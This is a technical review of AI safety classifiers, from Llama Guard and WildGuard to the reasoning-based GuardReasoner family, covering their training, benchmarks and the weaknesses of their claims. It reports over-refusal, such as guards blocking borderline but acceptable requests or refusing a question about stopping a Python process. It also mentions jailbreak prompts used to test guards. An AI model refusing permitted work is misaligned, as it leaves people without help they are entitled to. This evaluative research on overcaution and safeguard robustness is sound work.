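# GuardReasoner: safety classifiers that reason before they label

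## Before 2025: Llama Guard and classifiers that return only a label

GuardReasoner is a family of open guard models. A guard model is a separate model that screens the prompts people send to an AI system and the system's responses, and flags the harmful ones. Most guard models return only a verdict, sometimes with the name of a harm category. The GuardReasoner models write out reasoning steps before giving a verdict. A group based mainly at the National University of Singapore released the first model, for text, in January 2025 and described it in *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao et al., 2025). Later models in the family handle images, video and audio. The group's main claims are that the reasoning makes the verdicts more accurate and that it explains them. To judge these claims, readers need to know what guard models did without reasoning and how researchers score them.

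### Where a guard model sits

In a chatbot with a guard, the guard checks the user's prompt first. If it flags the prompt, the application returns a stock refusal and the main model never receives the prompt. Otherwise the main model answers, and the guard checks the prompt and answer together before the user sees anything. Developers can run either check alone. project-free-llama's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, a copy of one of Meta's model cards (the data sheets that accompany released models), describes the trade-off. Filtering inputs stops unsafe content early, while filtering outputs gives the main model a chance to answer a bad prompt safely, which would make blocking unnecessary. In some of Meta's internal tests, input filtering cut violations more than output filtering did, but it also raised the refusal rate more.

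Developers already train their main models to refuse harmful requests, but a separate guard model adds redundancy. Chi, Karn and colleagues note in *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (2024) that an attacker has to get past the main model's own training and the guard at the same time. In *WILDGUARD* (2024), Rao, Han and colleagues tested WildGuard, a guard model from the Allen Institute for AI, by running 2,000 harmful jailbreak prompts (prompts disguised to slip past safety training) against the chat model Tulu-2. Filtering prompts and responses with WildGuard cut the attacks' success rate from 79.8% to 2.4%. On a version of Tulu-2 with extra safety training, the rate fell from 2.3% to 0.7%. The test prompts were generated by the same method as part of WildGuard's training data, so attackers using new methods would probably succeed more often.

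*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) points out that a guard also lets developers choose which kinds of harm to filter without retraining the main model. The drawback is false refusals. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) reports that filtering both inputs and outputs with Llama Guard 3 roughly halved the rate at which two Llama 3 models complied with requests for help with cybercrime, but it also blocked 10% of borderline but acceptable requests. Filtering outputs alone blocked 2% of these.

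### Llama Guard step by step

Meta released the first Llama Guard in December 2023. Tools for moderating online content already existed, but Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, found them a poor fit for chatbots. None of them treated the user's messages and the AI's messages as separate problems, each enforced one fixed policy, and developers could reach them only through a paid or hosted interface. So the team took a small general language model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and trained it to classify conversations by following written instructions. Each input has four parts:

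1. A task line, which tells the model whether to check the user's messages or the AI's.
2. A numbered list of harm categories, with a description of what each one allows and forbids. The original list had six: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning.
3. The conversation.
4. The output format. The first line must be "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" a second line gives the codes of the violated categories.

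In the Llama Guard team's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the AI suggests stealing one from a zoo. The correct output is "safe" when the task line is set to the user, and "unsafe" followed by the code for criminal planning when it is set to the AI. "Safe" and "unsafe" are each a single token (the unit of text that a language model produces at one step), so the model's probability for "unsafe" can also serve as a score. A developer who prefers false alarms to misses can lower the threshold.

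To train Llama Guard, Meta took prompts from a public Anthropic dataset, had an internal Llama model write cooperative and refusing responses to them, and asked its in-house red team to label the results. This produced 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. Meta used three quarters of them for training, which took a single pass over the data on one eight-GPU machine. Two changes to the training examples taught the model to use the category list in its input instead of memorising the six categories. In some examples, Meta deleted random categories that the conversation did not violate. In others, it deleted every violated category and changed the correct answer to "safe".

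Inan and colleagues reported results as the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure that covers every possible threshold and has a maximum of 1. On prompts from their own test set, Llama Guard scored 0.945, against 0.764 for OpenAI's moderation service. On OpenAI's test set, Llama Guard scored slightly lower than OpenAI's service, 0.847 against 0.856. A guard does best on data labelled under its own policy. Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, the model card for the third version, gives this as the reason why comparisons between guards are not straightforward. The same problem affects the later comparisons in this report.

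Later versions of Llama Guard widened its coverage but remained label-only guards, which return a verdict and sometimes a category code, but no reasoning. Llama Guard 2 (April 2024) switched its base model to Llama 3, and Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists 11 categories for it, from violent crimes to sexual content. Llama Guard 3 (July 2024) has 14 categories, covers eight languages and can check an AI system's use of search and code tools. On Meta's English test of responses, it wrongly flagged 4.0% of harmless items, compared with 8.1% for version 2. Llama Guard 3 Vision (November 2024) added images, one per prompt. Chi and colleagues found that it caught 91.6% of harmful responses but only 62.3% of harmful prompts. They attributed the lower figure to ambiguous prompts. When someone sends a photograph of several objects and asks "how do I buy this", for example, the answer depends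 on which object they mean. Llama Guard 4 (April 2025) checks both text and images with one 12-billion-parameter model and accepts several images at once.

### WildGuard and the three tasks

Llama Guard performs two classification tasks: prompt harmfulness detection, which classifies whether the user's request is harmful, and response harmfulness detection, which classifies whether the AI's answer is. WildGuard added refusal detection, which detects whether the AI declined to answer. A developer who wants to know whether a model refuses too much needs this third label, because a helpful answer and a needless refusal can both be labeled harmless. In an example from Rao and colleagues, a user asks how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). A correct answer is harmless, and so is a refusal that mistakes the question for a request for instructions for violence.

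Rao and colleagues also published WildGuard's data, which Meta had not done for Llama Guard's training set. The data consists of 86,759 training items and a separate test set labelled by people, and it includes jailbreaks, plain requests, and harmless prompts that look dangerous. Much later work, including GuardReasoner, builds on this data.

Llama Guard has no refusal output, so to score it on detecting refusals, Rao and colleagues counted "safe" as a refusal and "unsafe" as compliance. This rule wrongly counts a helpful answer to a harmless question as a refusal. On responses to XSTest, a benchmark for excessive refusal, Llama Guard 2 got an F1 score (explained below) of 64.1%, and 85.0% when the researchers kept only the harmful prompts. WildGuard got 92.8% on the full set. Liu and colleagues later appear to have miscopied some of these results. For six guards, the XSTest refusal scores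 they print are identical to Rao and colleagues' response harmfulness scores on that benchmark. They list Llama Guard 2 at 90.8% instead of 64.1%, and WildGuard at 94.7% instead of 92.8%. The error, if it is one, mostly raises the scores of the guards that GuardReasoner is compared with.

### F1 scores and weighted averages

Most papers on guard models report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Suppose a test set has 1,000 prompts, 100 of them harmful, and a guard flags 120 prompts, of which 80 really are harmful. Precision is the share of flags that are right, 80/120 or 66.7%. Recall is the share of harmful prompts that the guard caught, 80/100 or 80%. Then

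F1 = 2 × (0.667 × 0.80) / (0.667 + 0.80) = 72.7%.

The guard's accuracy would be 94%, much higher than its F1, but a guard that flagged nothing would have 90% accuracy and an F1 of zero. That is why researchers prefer F1 here. A weakness of F1 is that it changes with the share of harmful prompts in the test set, even when the guard stays the same. If half of the 1,000 prompts were harmful, and the guard still caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged the same share of harmless ones, its F1 would rise to 86.7%.

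Averages over several benchmarks raise a further problem. Liu and colleagues weight each benchmark by its number of samples. Here are their six benchmarks for prompt harmfulness, with the F1 scores they give for Llama Guard 3:

| Benchmark | Prompts | Share of total | Llama Guard 3, F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 2,853 | 40.8% | 53.12 |
| WildGuardTest | 1,756 | 25.1% | 76.18 |
| OpenAIModeration | 1,680 | 24.0% | 79.69 |
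| AegisSafetyTest | 359 | 5.1% | 71.39 |
| HarmBench | 239 | 3.4% | 98.94 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 1.4% | 99.50 |

The weighted average is 68.47%, while the plain mean of the same six numbers is 79.80%. Most of the gap comes from ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts with its own definition of toxicity, because it is the largest set and Llama Guard 3 does worst on it. Weighting by size is defensible, since a score from 100 prompts is noisy, but it makes the average for this task depend largely on ToxicChat. Liu and colleagues then average the three tasks equally to get the overall score, so refusal detection, which Llama Guard was never built to do, counts for a third of it.

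### How developers train guards, with and without reasoning

Chain-of-thought reasoning means that a language model writes intermediate steps before its answer, so that each later word, the verdict included, can depend on those steps. Four training terms come up repeatedly in work on GuardReasoner:

- Supervised fine-tuning shows a model inputs paired with the outputs it should have produced, and adjusts it to make those outputs more probable. Llama Guard and WildGuard both came about this way, with labels as the outputs.
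- Preference training uses pairs of outputs for the same input, one better and one worse. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form, raises the probability of the better output relative to the worse one while keeping the model close to a frozen reference copy.
- Reinforcement learning lets the model produce its own outputs, scores them with a reward, and makes high-scoring outputs more probable.
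- Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is the reinforcement learning method that Zhu, Liu and colleagues used in *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026). It samples several outputs for one input and scores each against the group's average.

### Three complaints about label-only guards

Liu and colleagues built GuardReasoner in answer to three faults they saw in the guards of 2023 and 2024.

GuardReasoner first argues that plain fine-tuning on labels limits a guard's ability to reason, and therefore its accuracy. The table above shows that existing guards made many mistakes, but it is much less clear that missing reasoning caused them, since training data also matter a great deal. No version of WildGuard reasons, yet its F1 on jailbreak prompts fell from 85.5% to 77.1% when Rao and colleagues removed the synthetic jailbreaks from its training set. Separating the two causes takes a same-base comparison,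 in which researchers train one base model on the same data with and without reasoning.

Liu and colleagues also object that a label comes without an explanation. A human moderator can see from a code such as "S2" which rule the guard applied, but not what in the conversation broke it. Inan and colleagues had already suggested that later guards might add explanations. But the text a model writes before its verdict may not give the real reason for that verdict.

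The last complaint is that label-only guards depend on harm categories written by hand, and so struggle with new kinds of harm. This is only partly true of Llama Guard, because the category list is part of the input and a developer can replace it. Inan and colleagues tried this on OpenAI's test set. Llama Guard scored 0.837 on their precision-recall measure with its original categories, 0.847 with OpenAI's categories in the prompt, and 0.872 with two to four examples per category as well, which is better than OpenAI's own service. Meta still supports replacing the categories, and the Llama Guard 4 page of its *Model Cards & Prompt formats* includes a template with category descriptions that developers can rewrite. But someone still has to think of a harm before adding it. The training trick with deleted categories even makes new harms harder to discover, since it teaches the model to answer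 "safe" when a conversation breaks only rules that the list leaves out.

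## January 2025: GuardReasoner's training and its scores against Llama Guard

Liu and colleagues trained GuardReasoner in three sizes, starting from Meta's general language models Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B (B stands for billion parameters). The public datasets for training guards contained labels but no reasoning, so the team had to produce the reasoning first. In the first stage of training, the model learns to reproduce written-out reasoning that ends in the correct labels. In the second, it trains on examples that it gets right on some attempts and wrong on others.

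### Reasoning written with the answer in view

The team built their training set, GuardReasonerTrain, from four public datasets: 86,759 items from WildGuard's training set, 27,186 from BeaverTails (questions with AI answers), 10,798 from Nvidia's Aegis set and 2,801 from ToxicChat. For each item, they gave GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, the user's prompt, the AI's response and the correct labels for the three tasks. They instructed it to write one to ten reasoning steps per task, keep each step as small as possible, make the reasoning consistent with the result, and finish by repeating the labels. The finished set has 127,544 examples, more than two thirds of them from WildGuard, and 460,659 reasoning steps.

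GPT-4o already had the verdict on each prompt and only had to justify it, not work out whether the prompt was harmful. This has the advantage of keeping GPT-4o's own classification mistakes out of the training labels. But the justifications do not record how anyone reached the verdicts, and where a dataset's label is wrong, GPT-4o argued for the wrong answer.

Wrong labels are probably not rare. Rao and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-4 to label WildGuard's training set, although Liu and colleagues describe the labels in their source datasets as human-annotated. Rao and colleagues had people check 500 of the items, and these checkers agreed with GPT-4 on 92% of the labels for prompt harmfulness, 95% for refusal and only 82% for response harmfulness.

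### Reasoning SFT

The first training stage is reasoning SFT (R-SFT), supervised fine-tuning on examples that contain reasoning steps followed by the correct labels. The guard receives an instruction I, the user's prompt X and the AI's response S. The instruction names the three tasks and asks for step-by-step thinking, but leaves out the answers that GPT-4o had. The guard has to produce the reasoning R and the labels Y. Training minimises

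Loss = −E[ log P(R, Y | I, X, S) ]

Here P is the probability that the model gives to the target text, and E is the average over the training set. In words, the model changes so that GPT-4o's steps and the correct labels become more probable, given the conversation. A language model writes from left to right, so the logarithm splits into two parts:

log P(R, Y | I, X, S) = log P(R | I, X, S) + log P(Y | I, X, S, R)

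The first part rewards the model for writing the reasoning steps as GPT-4o wrote them, and the second for giving the right labels after those steps. A label-only guard trains on log P(Y | I, X, S) alone. Because the labels are a few words at the end of a much longer text, most of the tokens R-SFT trains the model to produce belong to the explanation.

GuardReasoner's instruction does not define "harmful". Llama Guard receives a list of categories with each conversation, but GuardReasoner has to learn its standard from the labels of four datasets, whose creators did not all agree on what counts as harmful.

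### Hard-sample DPO

The second stage is hard-sample DPO (HS-DPO), a form of preference training that concentrates on examples near the model's decision boundary. It works as follows:

1. The R-SFT model answers each training example several times, with enough randomness that the answers vary.
2. The team keeps the examples for which some outputs have correct labels and others do not. An example that the model always gets right has little left to teach, and one that it always gets wrong offers no correct output to prefer.
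3. The team trains three more models on different subsets of GuardReasonerTrain. These models make different mistakes and so find further hard examples, which the team adds to the pool.
4. From each example's outputs, the team picks one correct and one incorrect output at random and makes them a pair.
5. The model trains on these pairs, and examples with more wrong outputs carry more weight.

The loss for the last step is

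Loss = −E[ α · log σ(A − B) ]

A is β times the logarithm of a ratio: the probability that the model in training gives to the correct output, divided by the probability that the frozen reference copy gives to it. B is the same quantity for the incorrect output. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model stays to the reference copy. The loss falls as the correct output gains probability relative to the incorrect one. The weight α is

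α = 1 + Norm(wrong outputs − right outputs, γ)

Norm rescales the difference to between −γ and γ, and the team set γ to 0.2. If the rescaling is linear and each example has four outputs, an example with three wrong outputs and one right one has a difference of 2, the largest possible for a mixed example, and a weight of 1.2. An example with two of each has a weight of 1, and one with one wrong and three right has a difference of −2 and a weight of 0.8. At the start of training the model still matches its reference copy, so A − B is zero and log σ(0) is −0.693. The hardest of these examples then adds 0.83 to the loss and the easiest adds 0.55, so the weighting mildly favors hard examples. The whole stage also had a small effect, adding 0.7 points to the 8B model's average F1 in the team's own ablation.

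An output counts as correct here if its labels match the dataset's. Nobody checks the reasoning steps, so bad reasoning that ends in the right label can serve as the preferred output. A good model will also often "fail" on mislabelled examples, and the weighting then pushes it harder towards the wrong label.

### Scores on 13 benchmarks

Liu and colleagues tested the models on 13 benchmarks. Llama Guard 3 8B is a natural comparison for GuardReasoner 8B because both start from Llama 3.1 8B, so neither size nor base model can explain a difference in their scores. The table gives F1 scores in percent. The last column shows whether GuardReasoner's training data include a set from the same source as the benchmark.

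| Benchmark | GuardReasoner 8B | Llama Guard 3 8B | Difference | Shared source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompt harmfulness, weighted average** | 81.09 | 68.47 | +12.62 | |
| ToxicChat | 78.79 | 53.12 | +25.67 | Yes |
| WildGuardTest | 89.17 | 76.18 | +12.99 | Yes |
| AegisSafetyTest | 90.18 | 71.39 | +18.79 | Yes |
| OpenAIModeration | 72.00 | 79.69 | −7.69 | No |
| HarmBench | 91.86 | 98.94 | −7.08 | No |
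| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.50 | 99.50 | 0.00 | No |
| **Response harmfulness, weighted average** | 81.22 | 64.97 | +16.25 | |
| BeaverTails | 87.60 | 67.84 | +19.76 | Yes |
| WildGuardTest | 78.20 | 70.80 | +7.40 | Yes |
| SafeRLHF | 70.04 | 44.36 | +25.68 | Partly |
| XSTest | 94.34 | 87.67 | +6.67 | Partly |
| HarmBench | 85.47 | 85.07 | +0.40 | No |
| **Refusal detection, weighted average** | 89.96 | 56.32 | +33.64 | |
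| WildGuardTest | 88.91 | 54.29 | +34.62 | Yes |
| XSTest | 93.68 | 63.55 | +30.13 | Partly |

Averaged over the three tasks, GuardReasoner 8B scores 84.09% and Llama Guard 3 scores 63.25%. Refusal detection, which Llama Guard 3 has no output for, inflates this gap of 20.84 points, the figure given in the paper's abstract. Llama Guard 3's 63.55% on XSTest is close to the 62.9% and 64.1% that Rao and colleagues measured for the first two Llama Guards by counting "safe" as a refusal, so Liu and colleagues probably used the same flawed rule. On the two tasks that both models were built for, GuardReasoner 8B averages 81.2% and Llama Guard 3 averages 66.7%, a gap of about 14.4 points.

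Shared sources explain much of the remaining difference. GuardReasoner trained on items that the same teams had collected and labelled under the same standard as the test items, though not on the test items themselves. It leads by 7 to 35 points on the benchmarks marked "Yes" for a shared source. On the four marked "No", it trails twice, ties once and leads once by 0.4 points. On the three prompt benchmarks without a shared source, Llama Guard 3 averages 82.9% and GuardReasoner 75.7%, weighted by benchmark size.

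The cases marked "Partly" are harder to classify. The group behind BeaverTails also published SafeRLHF. Liu and colleagues link to a SafeRLHF training split among their seed data, but their count of training examples does not include it. The WildGuard team built the set of responses to XSTest's prompts, which come from another source, and modelled some of WildGuard's training prompts on XSTest's categories.

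Four benchmarks are too few to prove that GuardReasoner's advantage disappears on unfamiliar data. HarmBench's prompts and SimpleSafetyTests contain only harmful requests, so they don't measure how often a guard blocks harmless ones. On HarmBench's prompts, the F1 scores imply that Llama Guard 3 caught about 98% and GuardReasoner about 85%. Still, a developer whose traffic differs from the training sets should not expect a gain of 20 points, or even 14.

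WildGuard is a more informative comparison because it returns only labels, has 7 billion parameters, and was trained on data that makes up most of GuardReasoner's training set. It averages 81.96%, 2.13 points below GuardReasoner 8B. GuardReasoner 1B averages 81.75%, almost the same as WildGuard, with a seventh of the parameters. But WildGuard and GuardReasoner start from different base models, and GuardReasoner was trained on three additional data sources, so even the 8B model's small lead may not come from reasoning.

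Liu and colleagues also conclude that GuardReasoner is more robust to adversarial attacks, because it gains most on benchmarks that include them, such as ToxicChat, where it beats the next best model by 5.36 points. But WildGuardTest also contains jailbreaks, and GuardReasoner leads WildGuard by 0.27 points on that benchmark's prompts.

### GPT-4o and other general-purpose models

The team also tested general-purpose models as guards by asking them to classify the same conversations. The abstract gives GuardReasoner 8B a lead of 5.74 points over GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning, but the paper's table lists GPT-4o at 78.62%, which makes the lead 5.47 points. In the abstract of a 2025 workshop version, Liu and colleagues reported leads of 5.65 points over GPT-4o and 21.02 over Llama Guard 3. Both leads would follow if GuardReasoner averaged 84.27% and the other models' scores were unchanged.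 The differences are too small to matter, but the table is the better source for the lead.

Among the general models, Gemini 1.5 Pro (79.94%) and GPT-4 with reasoning (79.85%) scored higher than GPT-4o. OpenAI and Google have since replaced all of these models, so the results no longer show how a dedicated guard compares with a good general model.

The 8-billion-parameter GuardReasoner outscored GPT-4o, the much larger model that wrote the reasoning in its training examples. GPT-4o was given the correct labels when it wrote those examples, but not when it was tested. GuardReasoner learned its verdicts from the datasets and learned only how to word the reasoning from GPT-4o.

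These runs also give some early, mixed evidence on whether reasoning helps. It did not make up for a lack of training on the labels. Telling GPT-4o to think step by step raised its average from 73.72% to 78.62%, but the same instruction raised GPT-4's average by only 0.28 points. Two models trained to reason at length, OpenAI's o1-preview and Alibaba's QwQ-preview, averaged 74.63% and 56.55%.

### What the explanations look like

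In one published example from ToxicChat, a user proposes a role-playing game in which he is a mage who has just summoned a naked succubus, and asks what he sees. A label-only model that the team trained on the same source datasets returned "unharmful". GuardReasoner generated four reasoning steps: the request is a role-playing scenario, the nakedness could imply a sexual theme, the request could therefore "be seen as harmful", and it is harmful because of "the potential for adult-themed content". This conclusion matches ToxicChat's label.

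A moderator who reads this reasoning can see which detail mattered and dispute the verdict on that basis. The third step is the weak point because it moves from "adult-themed" to "harmful" without giving a rule that connects them. A site for adult fiction would want the opposite verdict, but GuardReasoner's standard instruction gives the site's operator no way to specify that.

In the same case, GuardReasoner generated the phrase "adult-themed content" instead of choosing a category from a list, which is what Liu and colleagues mean by open-ended categories. They argue that this freedom helps the guard recognise new kinds of harm. Their only support is one example from AegisSafetyTest, set beside Llama Guard 3's output, and Aegis is one of GuardReasoner's training sources. The example may therefore show only that the model can describe a familiar harm in free text, which is much easier than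 recognising one that no training label covered.

*GSPR* (2025), which presents a rival reasoning guard, treats the missing list as a limitation. Its table of the safety policies each guard covers lists 14 for Llama Guard, 167 for its own model and none for GuardReasoner.

### The relabelling study

To test whether the explanations are useful, Liu and colleagues collected the cases in which GuardReasoner 8B disagreed with a benchmark's label. Three annotators relabelled each case after being shown the original label, the model's prediction and its explanation. Their majority vote became the corrected label, and the team reports 93.8% agreement among them. Against the corrected labels, GuardReasoner's average rose from 84.09% to 90.98%. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that many of the apparent errors were errors in the benchmarks, and that the explanations helped people find them.

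Benchmark labels certainly contain mistakes, and some of these corrections are surely right. But the relabelling could not lower GuardReasoner's score. The annotators saw only cases that the model had supposedly got wrong, and because each label has two possible values, every change turned an error into a correct answer. Wrong labels that the model agreed with stayed in place. The annotators also read an argument for the model's verdict but none for the original label, so if a persuasive explanation led them to accept a wrong verdict, it would have counted as correct. No control group labelled the same cases without the explanations.

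The team rescored some other models on the corrected labels:

| Model | Responses, before and after | Gain | Refusals, before and after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner 8B | 81.22 → 86.98 | 5.76 | 89.96 → 96.05 | 6.09 |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 79.06 → 83.65 | 4.59 | 88.51 → 93.11 | 4.60 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 64.97 → 66.88 | 1.91 | 56.32 → 60.82 | 4.50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 77.04 → 80.51 | 3.47 | – | – |
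| GPT-4 | – | – | 90.27 → 90.53 | 0.26 |

The corrected labels raised Llama Guard 3's score on responses even though nobody had reviewed its errors or read its arguments, which suggests that some of the corrections were sound. Its gain was a third of GuardReasoner's, partly because a correction helps another model only where that model had also disagreed with the old label. The 1B model's larger gain is weak evidence that the corrections were sound, since it learned from the same examples as the 8B model and probably shares many of its judgements.

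The refusal labels in WildGuardTest give the most reason for doubt. GPT-4 originally outscored GuardReasoner 8B on them, 90.02% to 88.91%. After the relabelling, GuardReasoner scored 95.44% and GPT-4's score was still 90.02%. GuardReasoner's gain means that the annotators sided with it in more than half of the disputed cases. Either the changes helped and hurt GPT-4 equally, or the team did not rescore it on this set. The old labels had also been made with care. Rao and colleagues took the majority vote of three annotators on each item, then inspected the items on which GPT-4 disagreed. Their annotators agreed fairly well about refusals, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.72, but only moderately about harmful prompts and responses, at 0.55 and 0.50. When annotators disagree this much, an explanation arguing for one label could easily sway the vote.

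After reviewers objected, Liu and colleagues conceded much of this in a section on limitations. They called the study a "crude proxy for explainability" because it mainly measures whether people agree with a prediction after reading the reasoning. They had not tested whether the reasoning matches the final verdict, and wrote that doing so might reveal discrepancies. They left a fuller study to future work, citing a lack of time and annotators.

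## May 2025 to May 2026: extension to images, video and audio

A text-only guard cannot check a hateful meme, or an innocent-sounding question about a dangerous picture. In May 2025 much of the same group extended the method to images in *GuardReasoner-VL* (Liu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025). They kept the text model's R-SFT stage but replaced hard-sample DPO with reinforcement learning. They also dropped refusal detection, so the model returns two labels, one for the prompt and one for the response.

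### Training on images

The training set has 123,096 examples: 63,799 of text, 13,267 of images alone and 46,030 of text with an image. The text examples are half of the first GuardReasoner's training data. The image-only examples come from five collections, including ones of hateful memes and deceptive adverts, and the text-image pairs come from SPA-VL, a set of questions and answers about pictures. GPT-4o, given the correct labels, again wrote the reasoning. The base models for R-SFT were the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, Alibaba's general vision-language model.

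The team selected examples for the second stage by running the R-SFT model four times on every example and keeping those it got wrong all four times. HS-DPO had discarded such examples, but reinforcement learning can use them because the model keeps making new attempts, one of which may succeed. Like the HS-DPO selection, this filter probably collects mislabelled examples along with hard ones.

The team then made some examples harder by joining two at random. They ran the texts together, merged the images, and labelled the result harmful if either part was. These joined examples make up a fifth of the 12,000 used for reinforcement learning, and train the model to find harm hidden among harmless material, but not harm that arises only from a combination. *OMNIGUARD* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of such a combination, which the joining rule would label harmless, in the words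 "I want to fly" beside a photograph of a person on a rooftop.

### GRPO and a reward for length

The GRPO groups here have 16 outputs per example. Output i, with reward r_i, has the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. If all 16 outputs earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that example.

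Standard GRPO includes a KL penalty, which charges the model for drifting away from a reference copy of itself. The team removed it to let the model change more freely. They kept a second restraint, clipping, which compares an output's probability under the updated model with its probability under the model that wrote it. Once that ratio leaves the range from 1 − B to 1 + B, pushing it further earns nothing. B shrinks as training goes on:

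B at step s = 0.2 × (1 − 1/T) × (1 − 2/T) × … × (1 − s/T)

T is the total number of steps. The aim is to explore early and make finer adjustments later, but the formula shrinks the range fast. In a run of 100 steps, B would be about 0.11 after 10 steps and 0.02 after 20.

The reward starts from a score, r_safety, which is 1 if both labels are right, 0.5 if one is, and 0 if neither is or if the output breaks the required format. The full reward also depends on the length of the reasoning, on a scale from 0 to 1:

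r = (r_safety − 1) / min(length, β)²

Suppose that β is 1, as in the main model, and that one of the two labels is wrong. The numerator is then −0.5, so the reward is −0.5/0.25 = −2 at a length of 0.5 and −0.5 at a length of 1. Longer reasoning therefore reduces the penalty for a wrong answer, while a fully correct answer earns zero at any length. Liu and colleagues wanted the model to think longer about what it gets wrong, and the 7B model's outputs did grow longer during training. An odd side effect is that an output with both labels wrong at full length earns −1, which is higher than the −2 for an output with one label right at half length.

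A second version, GuardReasoner-VL-Eco, sets β to 1/6. One wrong label then gives a reward of −18 at any length above a sixth of the scale, so reasoning beyond that point no longer raises the reward. The larger number is harmless because GRPO rescales rewards within each group. The 7B model's average output fell from 208 tokens to 180, and its F1, averaged over the two tasks, fell from 78.33% to 77.22%. The 3B model's output fell from 213 tokens to 187, and its average F1 fell by 0.38 points.

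That saving is modest, because a label-only guard needs only a few tokens. *SingGuard* (2026), from a team at Ant Group, argues that long reasoning on every input adds delay and often improves accuracy little, because most moderation cases are clear. Its guard has a fast mode that returns a label directly, a slow mode that checks the content against each rule, and a hybrid mode that gives a first verdict and then decides whether to reason.

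### What the 19-point lead measures

The abstract that Liu and colleagues published at NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference, gives GuardReasoner-VL a lead of 19.27 points over the runner-up. These are the F1 scores behind it, in percent:

| Model | Prompts, all | Responses, all | Prompts, text only | Responses, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-VL 7B | 79.07 | 77.58 | 79.88 | 79.42 |
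| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 56.53 | 61.58 | 58.04 | 62.25 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision 11B | 48.03 | 54.01 | 67.24 | 59.28 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 41.77 | 57.24 | 81.09 | 81.22 |

The runner-up, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, is the general model from which GuardReasoner-VL started, and it had no training as a guard. The 19-point lead therefore reflects everything the team added, including the labelled data, and not just the reasoning. Text-only guards ranked lower because the team scored them zero on every benchmark with images. On text alone, GuardReasoner-VL trails the older GuardReasoner 8B by 1.2 points on prompts and 1.8 on responses.

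Llama Guard 3 Vision accepts images, but Meta built it to judge conversations about them, and it scored 0.48% on HarmImageTest, which contains only images. That benchmark supplies almost a quarter of the weight in the prompt average. The team made it from a fifth of its image collections, which it held back from training. The other benchmark with images comes from SPA-VL, also a training source. GuardReasoner-VL therefore had the advantage of being tested on images from the same sources as its training data, as its predecessor had with text.

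GuardReasoner-VL still beat Meta's guards in an outside test. In *SafeAtlas-VL*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran ten multimodal guards on seven tasks with images. GuardReasoner-VL averaged 75.6% in its 3B size and 73.6% in its 7B size, against 45.1% for Llama Guard 4 and 28.7% for Llama Guard 3 Vision. Their own SafeAtlas Guard 8B, which returns a safety level and a category without reasoning, reached 79.7%, so a guard can lead on images without writing any reasoning. This doesn't show that reasoning is useless, because SafeAtlas Guard has a newer base model and 1.5 million training examples, and GuardReasoner-VL 7B was one of the three judges that labelled its requests and responses.

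Comparing models trained from the same base is more informative. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL on their multimodal data with and without the reasoning. They report that the version with reasoning did better in both sizes, but show the margins only in a chart. Zhu, Wen and colleagues give numbers for OmniGuard, their guard for text, images, video and audio. Compared with training on labels alone, training with explanations raised the 7B model's average F1 from 75.7% to 77.2% on text, from 74.0% to 75.2% on images, from 79.8% to 81.4% on video and from 63.7% to 65.8% on audio. These gains of 1.2 to 2.1 points are consistent but far smaller than 19 points. OmniGuard's output format lists the verdict before the explanation. If the model writes them in that order, the benefit came from learning to explain, since the explanation comes too late to affect the verdict.

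### GuardReasoner-Omni

GuardReasoner-Omni added video to the family in February 2026. Zhu and colleagues trained the first version on 148,000 examples, in sizes of 2 and 4 billion parameters, with a reward that encouraged deeper reasoning on hard cases. A revision in May added audio and changed most of the rest. It uses 181,000 training examples, and its 3B and 7B models are built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni. The team calls it the first reasoning guard for text, images, video and audio, although OmniGuard had appeared in December 2025.

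Newer models wrote the reasoning, mainly Qwen3.5 for text, images and video, and MiMo-V2.5 for audio. They were still given the dataset's labels. In a new audit step, another model looked for gaps in the logic and for harmful details that the reasoning missed, and the model that wrote the reasoning then fixed these problems. The audit cannot reliably catch a wrong label, because it checks the reasoning against the dataset's label.

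For the GRPO stage, Zhu and colleagues sampled eight outputs per example and kept the examples with a mixture of right and wrong predictions, much as HS-DPO had done. They also reversed the treatment of length. The new reward is 1 for two correct labels, 0.5 for one and 0 for none, and only a fully correct output pays for its length:

Penalty = 0.4 × tanh((L − 250) / 250), for outputs longer than 250 tokens

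L is the number of tokens, and tanh rises from 0 towards 1. For a correct answer of 500 tokens, the penalty is 0.4 × tanh(1), or about 0.30, which leaves a reward of about 0.70. Because the penalty is always below 0.4, a correct answer always receives a higher reward than a half-correct one. The earlier reward did not guarantee this. Length does not affect the reward for a wrong answer.

GRPO with the penalty cut average output from about 280 tokens after the first stage to 177, while F1 rose by about one point on each task. GRPO without the penalty left the length at about 280. Zhu and colleagues did not train a label-only version, so their results do not show how much the reasoning itself contributed.

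### Ranking on text in 2026

The May revision also compares the whole family with newer text guards. The scores are weighted averages of F1, in percent, and the set of benchmarks differs somewhat from the one used in 2025.

| Guard | Writes reasoning | Text prompts | Text responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B, loose | No | 84.33 | 76.07 |
| GuardReasoner-Omni 3B | Yes | 83.75 | 75.29 |
| GuardReasoner-Omni 7B | Yes | 81.99 | 74.98 |
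| GuardReasoner 8B | Yes | 80.81 | 77.25 |
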